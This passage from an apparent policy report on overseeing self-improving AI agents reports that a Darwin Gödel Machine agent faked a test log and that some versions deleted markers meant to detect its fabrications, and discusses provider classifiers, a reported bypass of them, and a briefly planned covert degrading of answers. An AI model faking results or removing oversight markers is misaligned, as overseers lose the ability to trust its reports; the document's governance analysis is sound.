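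The encryption controls also support the reply, which is more persuasive for self-improvement than it was for encryption. One leaked encryption program gave every user the full benefit, but self-improvement is most dangerous when a group has the code, a strong model and a lot of compute. Such groups are mostly institutions, and deterring them could slow the field even if thousands of amateurs carried on.

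But under an American law, foreign groups such as the developers of the DGM and ELITE could still publish, and Americans could still read their work. The law would first deter American universities, even though they tend to publish their logs, warn users about the risks and let others check their results. Zhang and colleagues' repository, for instance, carries a warning that the agent's code may behave destructively. People who ignored the ban would take fewer such precautions.

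The reply also undercuts the case for restricting publication. If the law only has to influence institutions with a lot of compute, it can regulate what they run. A government can inspect a company's data centre and fine the company, and this would face a much weaker free-speech objection than trying to stop a student from posting a few Python files.

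## Can model providers stop self-improvement run through their services?

Many academic and hobbyist agents run on a commercial model, and the company selling access can refuse to serve them. Zhang and colleagues' setup instructions for the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, begin with access keys from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agent sends a key with every request, and the key identifies a paying account. The requests pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can read or refuse them, or close the account.

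A provider can do any of this within hours, without a new law. In June 2026, Anthropic tried to use this power against people who build frontier models, but it dropped the most controversial part within two days.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but came with extra safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked requests for cyberattacks, dangerous biology and distillation. If a classifier flagged a request, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

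Anthropic planned to handle requests about frontier model development differently. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage from the original system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. Fable 5 would still answer requests such as building the software for a large training run or designing AI chips, but less effectively, and Anthropic would not tell the user. To weaken the answers, Anthropic might alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal signals as it worked, or add a small fine-tuned change to its weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

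Anthropic's motive was close to the usual worry about recursive self-improvement. Recent models could speed up their own development, and Anthropic feared helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but those terms only restrain customers who are willing to follow them.

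Researchers noticed the passage within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, then at a think tank, said it strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hurt people who develop AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

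Anthropic apologised the next day for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said it had wanted to release the model quickly, in a post reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A visible safeguard takes longer to make robust, because people can probe it to find out what triggers it, and a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives. This is a sensible engineering argument, but it would justify hiding almost any restriction from customers.

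### What replaced them

Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, a flagged request in its apps goes to the latest Opus model, and the user is told which model answered. When a program calls the model directly, as a self-improving agent does, Anthropic blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason. The programmer can have a weaker model take over, so a refusal doesn't have to end the run.

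The rule was still in force in the autumn. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the rule targets a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure (software that spreads one training run over many chips), chip design, and low-level code for certain unusual chips. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. Anthropic charges for these refusals even if the model produces no output, to discourage people from testing the safeguards on a large scale. It says false positives are rare in this category but gives no rate.

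Most self-improvement done at universities and at home falls outside this target, because it changes only a scaffold or, like Karpathy's autoresearch, trains only a small model. Ren and colleagues ran self-improvement on Claude Opus 5.5, which also has safety classifiers, and got clear gains, so the classifiers evidently didn't stop it.

### What the terms of use forbid

The main providers' terms restrict customers from competing with them. Anthropic's commercial terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, forbid customers to build a competing product or service with Claude, or to train competing models, unless Anthropic approves. Customers also may not help anyone else do so. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 is narrower and bars customers from using a model's output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. An older version of OpenAI's terms allowed customers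 to develop models that mainly classify or organise data. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar customers from developing models that compete with its services.

These clauses don't depend on whether a system improves itself or how dangerous it is. A start-up that trains a rival chatbot on Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's terms even if people direct every step. A student whose agent rewrites its own scaffold breaks neither OpenAI's clause nor Google's, because a scaffold is not a model. Anthropic's wording is broad enough to cover a published coding agent that competes with Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent. But if Anthropic enforced the clause that way, it would lose many customers who run other coding agents on its models.

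The penalties are also mild for small customers. OpenAI can suspend a customer who breaks the rules and can claim lost profits, but the agreement normally caps the customer's total liability at what it paid in the previous twelve months. A university group that had spent $5,000 in that time would owe at most $5,000, unless its breach counted as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The main threat is losing access, which matters only if the group can't find another model that is nearly as good.

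Price may deter hobbyists more than these clauses do. In February 2026, Anthropic restricted the use of consumer subscriptions with outside agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. Anthropic told users to switch to access keys, for which it charges by the token. At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, an overnight run that read 20 million tokens and wrote two million would cost $300. The change applied to every outside agent, whether or not it modified itself.

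### Knowing the customer

A provider usually knows who pays for an account, but not who is using it or why. OpenAI requires accurate account details and forbids customers from trading access keys, but it can't tell from a name and a credit card what experiment someone is running.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls that required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A provider can therefore stop every experiment that depends on a model, but only by cutting off all its other customers too. A provider that can't reliably check nationality will struggle even more to identify customers whose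 agents improve themselves.

Verification is easier when customers apply for more access. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relaxes its biology safeguards for vetted people and organisations, and it planned to do the same for cybersecurity. A similar programme for AI research would suit university groups, which can prove who they are and submit a research plan. But Anthropic would then read the unpublished plans of possible competitors, so an independent body should probably do the vetting.

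Monitoring also requires stored requests, because without them a provider would have trouble noticing a pattern that develops over several days. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a violation. But Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model because of this retention policy, and a university with confidential data might do the same.

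### Telling a loop from ordinary coding

A provider can see much more than a cloud company that only rents out chips. Anthropic's classifiers check everything Fable 5 reads, including files and stored memory. In principle, they could detect an agent repeatedly working on its own source code and test results.

Programmers also send a coding agent's code to a model when they want it repaired, so a provider can't identify self-improvement from such a request alone. The work becomes self-improvement when the agent adopts the changes and uses them to make the next ones, which happens on the customer's computer. The provider can only infer this from later requests, and it can't see whether a person reviewed each version in between.

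Providers can recognise large training runs more easily than self-improving scaffolds, which have no comparably distinctive sign. Few customers have any reason to coordinate thousands of chips, which may be why Anthropic expected its hidden safeguards to affect so little traffic.

After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. But the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic already blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Each step of a self-improvement run is ordinary software development, so a similar margin around self-improvement would cover much of that work.

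Providers may struggle to detect even distillation, though they have a strong commercial reason to stop it. Anthropic refuses requests for its model's internal reasoning, which is useful for training other models. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert guesses that providers can't block such extraction completely without making their models less intelligent. He also complains that Anthropic has published too little for outsiders to judge its claims about Chinese distillation. He is right that outsiders can't check how well these defences work.

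### Research and competition

Hidden limits are especially harmful to research because they corrupt measurements. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' concern that academics could no longer benchmark the model properly. Suppose a group compares its agent before and after ten rounds of self-modification. If the later version's requests look more like frontier development and the provider secretly weakens the answers, the score may fall even though the agent has improved, and the group would unknowingly publish a false result. Safety researchers who tested only the public model would underestimate how much it could help with AI development.

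When a refusal is visible, researchers at least know that data is missing. The refusal can still ruin a study if it affects some versions of an agent more than others, and a group with a small budget has to pay for the ruined study.

It is hard to trust a company to decide which AI research is too dangerous when that research may also threaten its business. Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5, and its rule is explicitly about competing models. In 2025 it had already withdrawn access to Claude from one competitor, OpenAI, and, with less than a week's notice, most of the capacity it supplied to another, the coding start-up Windsurf. Lambert sees the hidden safeguards as an attempt to entrench Anthropic's lead. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the refusal to help rivals legitimate, even if the motives are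 partly competitive, but the secrecy a serious mistake.

The two motives are compatible, and outsiders can't measure how much each counted. Anthropic could make its safety argument more convincing by accepting comparable limits itself. In June it kept using its best model for its own research. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit fast.ai, proposed that the leading company should be the one to abstain. The 14-day wait Anthropic adopted in November is a small step in that direction.

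A refusal by one provider also has little effect if its competitors accept the customer. Wang and colleagues ran their largest Huxley-Gödel Machine experiment on an OpenAI model, so a ban by Anthropic alone would not have stopped it. The providers could agree on whom to refuse, but an agreement among competitors to turn away potential rivals might violate antitrust law. A legal duty to refuse would avoid that problem and let the government make the decision instead of the companies, though legislators would still have to define the prohibited conduct.

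### Moving to an open-weight model

A group that loses access to every commercial provider can switch to an open-weight model, and for scaffold experiments it may not lose much. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, made its large gains on one. Ren and colleagues' experiments with ELITE allow a rough comparison, because they used the method with both DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights are public, and Claude Opus 5.5. These are the average scores on the three benchmarks:

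| Model | Before self-improvement | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.7% | 76.1% | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 79.8% | 8.5 |

The DeepSeek agent finished less than four points behind the Claude agent and about five points above the Claude agent's starting score. But the two runs started from different scaffolds, and the Claude figures come from a single run. A proper test would give both models the same starting scaffold, problems and budget.

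Ren and colleagues got less encouraging results when they reran the Darwin Gödel Machine on DeepSeek's model. The gains transferred worse than those from the original run on Claude, but the two experiments also used different benchmarks.

The loss would probably be greater for someone trying to train a new frontier model, which is the work Anthropic restricts, because open-weight models trail further behind on long tasks. But Anthropic's largest rivals have strong models of their own and don't need Claude, so the restriction hurts smaller developers most, such as start-ups and nonprofits that train models from scratch but have no frontier model to help them.

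These developers could instead improve the open models. On the day Fable 5 was released, Lambert wrote that Anthropic's policy had made his colleagues more determined to build models they could trust, modify and control. Refusals could therefore drive research out of the providers' sight, the same risk Gomes sees in restricting open weights.

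## Can universities and research funders oversee self-improvement experiments?

A university can question its researchers before an experiment starts, which a model provider can hardly do. But most universities would have no reason to review a self-improvement experiment, because their ethics boards review research on people. Stanford has made a review of wider risks a condition of some AI grants. This works only if the researchers need the grant, which they may not, because self-improvement experiments have become very cheap.

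### What an ethics board reviews

In the United States, university ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs), apply the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations on human-subjects research. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with that person, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A government-funded study of human subjects can't begin until the university certifies that an IRB has approved it, unless an exemption applies.

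The Common Rule covers research on living individuals, so it normally doesn't apply to an agent that edits its own code and then attempts programming problems. Even when a study does have human subjects, the institutional review board (IRB) is not supposed to consider the wider dangers. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* quotes the passage that tells IRBs to ignore "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

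A review board would examine very little of a project like the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). Zhang and colleagues state that the project involved no human subjects and collected no personal data, so it needed no IRB approval. Its university partner is in Canada, which has its own rules, but an American board would probably have treated it the same way. The board would first ask whether the project involved human subjects, and its review would end there without considering what the agent could do to other computers.

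Sakana AI's researchers chose their own safeguards for the experiments in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated environments) with time limits and restricted network access, and an archive recorded every change to their code. The paper reports that one agent faked a log to show that its code had passed tests it had never run. When the researchers rewarded the system for not inventing such results, some versions removed the markers used to detect the inventions, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers could trace this in the archive, which no ethics board had required them to keep.

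An IRB would get involved if the group recruited programmers to work with the evolved agent or let the agent read volunteers' private email. The board would ask about consent and privacy, and it might ask whether a self-modifying agent could mishandle the volunteers' data, but it wouldn't ask what might happen if other people built on the method.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020, was designed to cover what IRBs leave out. It works through the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds AI research at the university. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the procedure:

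1. Applicants attach a statement, usually about a page long, that names the project's risks to society and says how the design will reduce them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on their academic merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to the ESR.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows the general field and one from a different discipline. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
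4. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some of the applicants to respond or change their plans.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and HAI releases the money. If the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's leadership decides.

In its first year, the panel reviewed proposals for six large grants and 35 small seed grants. It sent back 16 of them (39%), including all six large ones, and eventually supported all 41.

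Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design, though given the small sample, the true share could plausibly be between 37% and 77%. In interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change, but six more expected the review to affect their later work. The results probably overstate the review's benefits, because some participants had applied partly because of it and its designers carried out the evaluation.

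Eleven of the 16 interviewees thought the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of the 11 wanted it to try hard to improve the proposal first. Those who doubted that the panel should have this power were mainly engineers, the group most likely to build a self-improving agent.

The ESR has since grown. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) counted more than 160 reviewed proposals and $67 million in research funds. The Stanford Daily reports that the programme has started to expand beyond HAI. But Stanford HAI's *Seed Research Grants* page for a round that closed in September 2025 doesn't mention the review, so it is unclear whether HAI still requires it.

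The letter also describes a case that resembles the problem of self-improvement. Researchers wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and filling in the ESR's form made them realise that someone could use their tool to design poisons. The panel found their first precautions too weak. After consulting officials, companies and other scientists, the researchers decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the panel, which began to develop its own framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. A panel could develop rules for self-improving agents in the same way, starting with the first few proposals it receives.

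The panel would have to change its questions to cover self-improvement experiments, though. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* assigns risks during a study to the IRB and risks after the research is complete to the ESR. An agent that escapes its sandbox halfway through an experiment and damages a stranger's server fits neither description, because the stranger is not a human subject and the research is still going on. The panel also has little experience with such cases. Bias came up in 80% of the HAI projects it reviewed and deliberate misuse in 61%, but none of the seven most common risks was an AI system escaping its developers' control. The closest was errors by the tool or model, at 34%.

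### What funders ask

NSF judges proposals by their intellectual merit and their "broader impacts" on society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' criteria tend to emphasise public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention possible harm. A group could describe its self-improving agent as a way to fix software faster without mentioning the risks.

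NSF's *Proposal Preparation Instructions* list special procedures for research on human subjects, on live vertebrate animals, and on biology that others could misuse, but none for research on AI agents. An applicant who wants to build a self-rewriting agent therefore doesn't have to complete the extra steps required for a study of mice.

Congress set a broader requirement in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which directs NSF to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it evaluates proposals. In 2024, NSF's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* asked the public how to do this. The Stanford group suggested that applicants describe potential harms as well as benefits, and that NSF add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels, which would probably take less time than setting up a separate review. NSF has since archived the request.

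The agency's more recent changes address other problems. Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated its Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI* explains that, for awards from 8 December 2025, misconduct includes fabricating results with AI tools. This could apply to a group that knowingly published an AI agent's faked test log, but it doesn't restrict the experiment itself. R&D World reports that NSF's draft new proposal rules would deny funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which concerns infectious agents and toxins. The draft explicitly exempts research done only on computers from that ban.

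British and European funders have also asked applicants about more than scientific merit. Horizon Europe, the European Union's current research programme, includes questions about AI in its ethics self-assessment. *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* reports that two large British funds required a statement of up to 3,500 characters on gender equality, and suggests that funders could adapt such requirements to AI. A few paragraphs on what an agent may change, and who checks it, would be no harder to write. But applicants may miss important risks. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, which concerns Horizon Europe's predecessor, cites evidence that researchers are generally poor at spotting ethics issues in their own work.

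No known funding condition from 2025 or 2026 names autonomous or self-improving agents. One may exist, though, because funders often put special terms in individual calls for proposals.

Conditions on publicly funded computing time could be stronger than conditions on grants, because a computing centre can stop a job that breaks the rules. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge resources provided partly by the Canadian government and the province of Ontario, so public bodies might have had some influence over the Darwin Gödel Machine. But a computing centre could have controlled only the sandbox, not the commercial models the agents used. A centre could have supervised nearly all of the Mendel Gödel Machine, because its model and agents can run on the same eight chips.

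### Who would escape review

Grant conditions don't cover experiments cheap enough to run without a grant. In one round of HAI's seed grants, 32 teams shared $2.37 million, an average of about $74,000 each. That average would pay for three of the original DGM runs or about 9,000 runs of ELITE. A doctoral student can pay for a single ELITE run out of pocket. A university could close part of this gap by applying its rule to all research by its staff and students, regardless of who pays.

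Partnerships with companies are harder for universities to oversee. Three of the DGM's five authors list Sakana AI as an affiliation, and the company wants future versions to also improve the training of the underlying models. If a university refused to approve that experiment, the company could run it alone. A university can still refuse to lend its staff and computers, which matters more to a small company than to a large one.

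Universities and funders mostly can't oversee students' own projects. The Common Rule covers student researchers only when they study people, and the ESR's formal review covers only those who apply for participating grants. A student who runs an agent at home on a personal account might never tell anyone at the university, and hobbyists and start-ups aren't part of a university at all.

Reviewers also need the right expertise. The ESR's panellists have come from fields including anthropology, philosophy, medicine and computer science. One project team told them that a question about nearby indigenous communities rested on a misunderstanding of how sea levels change. The panel reasonably accepted the explanation, but a panel that can't tell whether a sandbox is secure would also have to take the researchers' word for it. At least one reviewer should be a security engineer.

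The ESR takes one to two weeks, which is tolerable for a year-long project but too slow to repeat for every run of a method as quick as ELITE. IRBs require researchers to get approval when they change a study's design, but a self-modifying agent changes its own design many times in one run. A panel should therefore approve limits for a whole project, such as which files the agent may edit, which websites it may reach and how much it may spend. Researchers would need new approval only to exceed those limits.

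### What should trigger a review

The term "self-improving AI" would be a poor trigger for oversight, for the same reason that it makes a poor legal definition. A university could instead ask about specific features of the experiment.

One possible trigger for panel review is an agent changing a model's weights without a person approving each change. This would exempt the DGM, whose models stay frozen, but cover SEAL's experiment with a small Llama model and an overnight run of Karpathy's autoresearch. Neither seems dangerous enough to need a panel. The trigger would work better with a minimum level of capability, so that it covered an agent retraining a strong coding model but not one experimenting with a tiny model.

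Open internet access is a better trigger for review, because it determines whom a failed experiment can hurt. An agent with a web connection and someone's passwords could damage other people's systems even if it never changed a model's weights. The university could treat a sandbox as closed if it can reach only one model provider. Without this exception, every agent that uses a commercial model would need a review.

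The DGM's faked logs and missing markers suggest that an agent's ability to alter the tests or monitoring its supervisors rely on should also trigger oversight. That trigger would have covered the DGM's experiment on invented results, which a rule about weights or internet access would not have covered.

A workable rule might require a full review if any of these three features is present, and a one-page declaration otherwise. University biosafety committees already sort genetic engineering experiments by risk in this way. Staff could check the declarations. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a similar first check at Stanford would roughly halve the number of proposals that the faculty panel has to read.

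The system would depend on honest declarations, but a careful group would have little reason to lie. Zhang and colleagues, for example, already used most of the precautions a panel would probably demand.

### Academic freedom

Some of the Stanford engineers worried that a panel with a veto would stop important research because of harms that might never happen. One argued that ethical concerns about a project's outcome could make it even more important to study. This objection is serious for self-improvement, since someone has to study how these agents cheat before anyone can prevent it. A veto could also be overused, since at least one ESR panellist wanted to veto several projects, all of which the panel eventually supported.

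Bernstein and colleagues reply that the ESR doesn't threaten academic freedom, because researchers can look for money elsewhere. That is true when only one institute at one university requires the review, but it also lets a dangerous project find other funding. If every funder adopted the same review, researchers would lose that freedom. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that a wider scheme would raise harder questions, and recommend that the panel publish the principles it applies.

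A university can regulate how researchers run an experiment without deciding what they may study. A group that has to keep its agent in a sandbox and save the logs can still test any idea about self-improvement that doesn't require leaving the sandbox. A few questions can't be answered there, such as how an agent behaves with real accounts on the open internet. If a review panel refuses an experiment on one of those questions, it should have to explain why in writing, and the researchers should be able to appeal to people outside the panel.

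## Would researchers withhold self-improvement methods from publication?

Researchers decide how much of their method to publish. University groups that build self-improving agents currently publish nearly everything, and the main machine-learning conferences encourage them to. Frontier companies withhold much more, mostly for commercial reasons.

### What ICLR accepted in 2026

ICLR, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted papers on the two best-known self-improving coding agents for its 2026 meeting. Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine as a poster, and Wang and colleagues got one of the scarcer oral slots for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

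The meeting, held in Rio de Janeiro in April, also included a workshop on recursive self-improvement. The workshop is in ICLR's programme, although Field and colleagues place it at ICML. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists 110 papers for it. A talk in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026) introduced PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can automate post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable one. Automating post-training is closer to autonomous successor training than anything the DGM did.

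The call for papers for the ICLR workshop listed six themes, one of which combined alignment, security and safety. Authors had to disclose their funding and any use of AI, but they did not have to describe possible harms, and the call did not suggest withholding dangerous methods. Tencent and Meta sponsored the workshop, and the organisers included employees of both companies, Google DeepMind and ByteDance. Large companies evidently follow this research, so they would probably notice a useful method soon after publication.

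Zhang and colleagues warn in their paper that if a benchmark misses some important property, self-modification could amplify the resulting flaw over many generations, and that the agents' code could become too complex for people to understand. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that better coding agents could help someone write harmful programs, but conclude that the benefits of the research outweigh the risks. They promised to release the code, the prompts and the full logs, leaving out only components that give an agent elevated access to a computer. Withholding those components makes accidents less likely, but everything essential to the method would still be public.

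### What the conferences' rules require

NeurIPS has the most detailed rules. Its code of ethics lists eight areas of concern, including safety, security and surveillance, but not self-improvement. NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. A researcher who builds a self-improving agent would have to consider it under the general headings of safety and security, which cover foreseeable misuse, side effects and serious accidents.

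NeurIPS reserves the right to punish violations, including by revoking a paper's publication, according to its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors must fill in a checklist that covers their paper's effects on society, but they don't need to write a separate section on them. The conference asked for such a section in 2020, then made the checklist compulsory (NeurIPS, 2021).

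If the ordinary reviewers flag a paper, ethics reviewers examine it and suggest changes, which aren't binding. NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as not punitive, but says the programme committee may in rare situations reject a paper that grossly violates the code. When this happened in the past, the authors received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS doesn't name the rejected papers or describe the violations. There is no known case of a leading conference refusing a self-improvement method as too dangerous.

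The other venues are less demanding about speculative risks. ICML's *Research Ethics* says authors should discuss risks directly associated with their methods, but speculative uses of general-purpose methods "need not be addressed comprehensively". An improved method for evolving coding agents is general-purpose, and many reviewers would consider an intelligence explosion speculative. The journal TMLR likewise asks authors to discuss social consequences without speculating excessively.

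ICLR describes its code of ethics as a set of principles rather than prescriptive rules. Under the code, researchers should minimise harm, and the conference may refuse work that violates it. ICLR last reviewed the code in August 2020, years before anyone built an agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Reviewing papers one at a time is also poorly suited to this problem. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) points out that real-world effects often come from the combined progress of many papers, so they are hard to attribute to any one. Most self-improvement papers add a few percentage points on a benchmark. If fifty such papers together create a danger, no reviewer will see it in any single paper. Reviewers are also busy. ICLR (2026) reached decisions on 13,763 papers using 76,139 reviews, about 5.5 per paper.

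Some conference rules discourage withholding methods. NeurIPS expects enough information for others to reproduce a result, and ICLR asks for methods to be transparent and reproducible. If authors submit code that others can't run, NeurIPS requires an explanation. Its examples of acceptable reasons are specialised hardware and proprietary software, not danger. NeurIPS does recommend controlled access to models with a high risk of misuse, but a paper that reported a large gain and kept the method secret would probably fail ordinary review. To encourage researchers to withhold dangerous methods, a conference would first need a way to accept papers that leave them out, perhaps by letting a few trusted reviewers check the method in private.

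### GPT-2 and staged release

In the best-known attempt at withholding in AI, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but kept back the weights of its larger versions, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It called its plan a staged release, an idea borrowed from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw typically warns the software's maker before telling the public.

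*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the reaction to OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI's delay lasted several. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that generated fake news, to study the threat. The team published the code at once but for several months shared the larger model weights only with researchers who asked by email.

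OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Delaying the release had given people time to look for problems, though critics could conclude that it had been pointless. The company was less open with its later models. It offered GPT-3 only as a service in 2020, and in 2023 it declined to publish GPT-4's size, architecture or training method, citing competition as well as safety.

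GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent for self-improving agents. OpenAI published the method but withheld the weights, and this was an obstacle for people who couldn't afford the training run. The DGM has no new weights to withhold. It consists entirely of a method and code, which anyone with access to a good model can use.

### Does publication help misuse or defence?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because people on both sides of the GPT-2 debate were borrowing arguments from computer security without checking whether they applied. Their framework compares how much a publication helps people cause harm with how much it helps people prevent it.

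Publication helps attackers only if they wouldn't have obtained the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. It therefore matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. The same two conditions apply to defenders, but their benefit also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

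The balance between helping attackers and helping defenders differs greatly between fields. A company can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically, so publishing the flaw usually helps defence. By contrast, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete solution was to replace the lock system in each building. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

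Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. But their framework leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a publication that harms security may still be worthwhile overall.

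The framework is mainly about deliberate misuse, while the main worry about self-improvement is that someone loses control of a system through accident or carelessness. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending the framework to careless users. In that case, researchers might also be able to prevent harm by fixing the technology before they publish it.

The table applies these factors to the DGM and to a hypothetical method that would let a small group use a few chips to train a model stronger than today's best.

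| Factor | A scaffold method such as the DGM | Training a stronger model on a few chips |
|---|---|---|
| Would careless or malicious users find it anyway? | Probably, since several groups had similar ideas | Most wouldn't; a frontier company might |
| Could they use it? | Yes, with the code and a rented or downloaded model | Yes, if the method really needs only a few chips |
| Is the publication enough to cause severe harm? | Apparently not, because the model limits the agent | Possibly |
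| What would defenders learn? | How agents cheat on tests and which precautions work | Something about the threat, but no obvious remedy |
| Is there an effective defence? | Partly: sandboxes, hidden tests and software patches | No reliable one |
| How easily would it spread? | Each user has to adopt the precautions | Every user in the world would have to adopt them |

Based on these factors, researchers should publish the DGM and at least delay publishing the hypothetical method. Most future work will fall between the two, and researchers may disagree about where.

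It also matters which part of the work researchers withhold. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that code is especially useful to less capable users, because experts can write their own from the description in the paper. If a university group published its idea but withheld the code, it would hinder hobbyists much more than frontier companies. To slow the companies, which have the chips to make self-improvement dangerous, the group would have to withhold the idea.

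### Preprints, rivals and careers

A conference's decision on a paper comes too late to stop the method from spreading. Zhang and colleagues posted their paper in May 2025, eleven months before the ICLR meeting, and NeurIPS's official template includes a setting for papers that authors post online themselves. If a conference rejects a paper that is already online, the authors lose prestige, but anyone can still read it. A norm of withholding would have to take effect before the preprint appears, when perhaps only the authors and a few colleagues know about the method.

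Other groups often have the same idea. Zhang and colleagues credit Robeyns and colleagues with a concurrent system in which, as in the DGM, a single agent solves coding problems and edits its own code. They also cite two related systems from 2024. Keeping the DGM secret would therefore have barely delayed the general idea, though the archive of old versions, the DGM's main novelty, might have taken longer to appear elsewhere.

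A norm of withholding could still delay publication if nearly everyone followed it, but partial compliance would achieve little. Suppose that groups independently discover a certain method at random times, on average four times a year. If all of them publish, the method becomes public after three months on average. If half of them withhold it, the average wait is six months, and if 90% do, it is two and a half years. The real delay would be shorter, because these figures assume that nothing leaks and that nobody gets the idea from rumours.

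Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that withholding is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is the right question for a conference that is writing a policy, but it is much less persuasive to a doctoral student who expects a rival to publish next month. By withholding, the student would lose the credit for being first, and possibly a job that depended on it, and would delay the method's publication by only a few weeks. ICLR's code of ethics says that people who create new ideas should expect to receive credit for them.

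Many academics would also have to start believing that their work could be dangerous. One participant in Field and colleagues' interviews said academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another, who worked at a frontier company, thought academics feared losing funding. A researcher who withheld a method for safety reasons would face the same suspicion, and others might also think the results didn't hold up.

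### Secrecy in the companies

Frontier companies can keep secrets more easily, because they pay their researchers whether or not they publish and can bind them with contracts. In 2025, Field and colleagues asked participants whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for keeping them internal, preserving a competitive advantage, came up in 12 interviews. Scarce computing power came up in ten, and concern about spreading the capability in only six.

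These predictions are about models and don't show how companies treat their methods. Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's 2026 assessment are better evidence of that, though Anthropic may have made them for safety as well as competitive reasons.

Company secrecy probably keeps more know-how from diffuse actors than any academic norm could. It isn't complete, since leaks through departing employees, espionage or parallel discovery came up in three of the interviews. It also doesn't slow the company that keeps the secret, which can use its own methods and read everything universities publish.

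### What secrecy would cost

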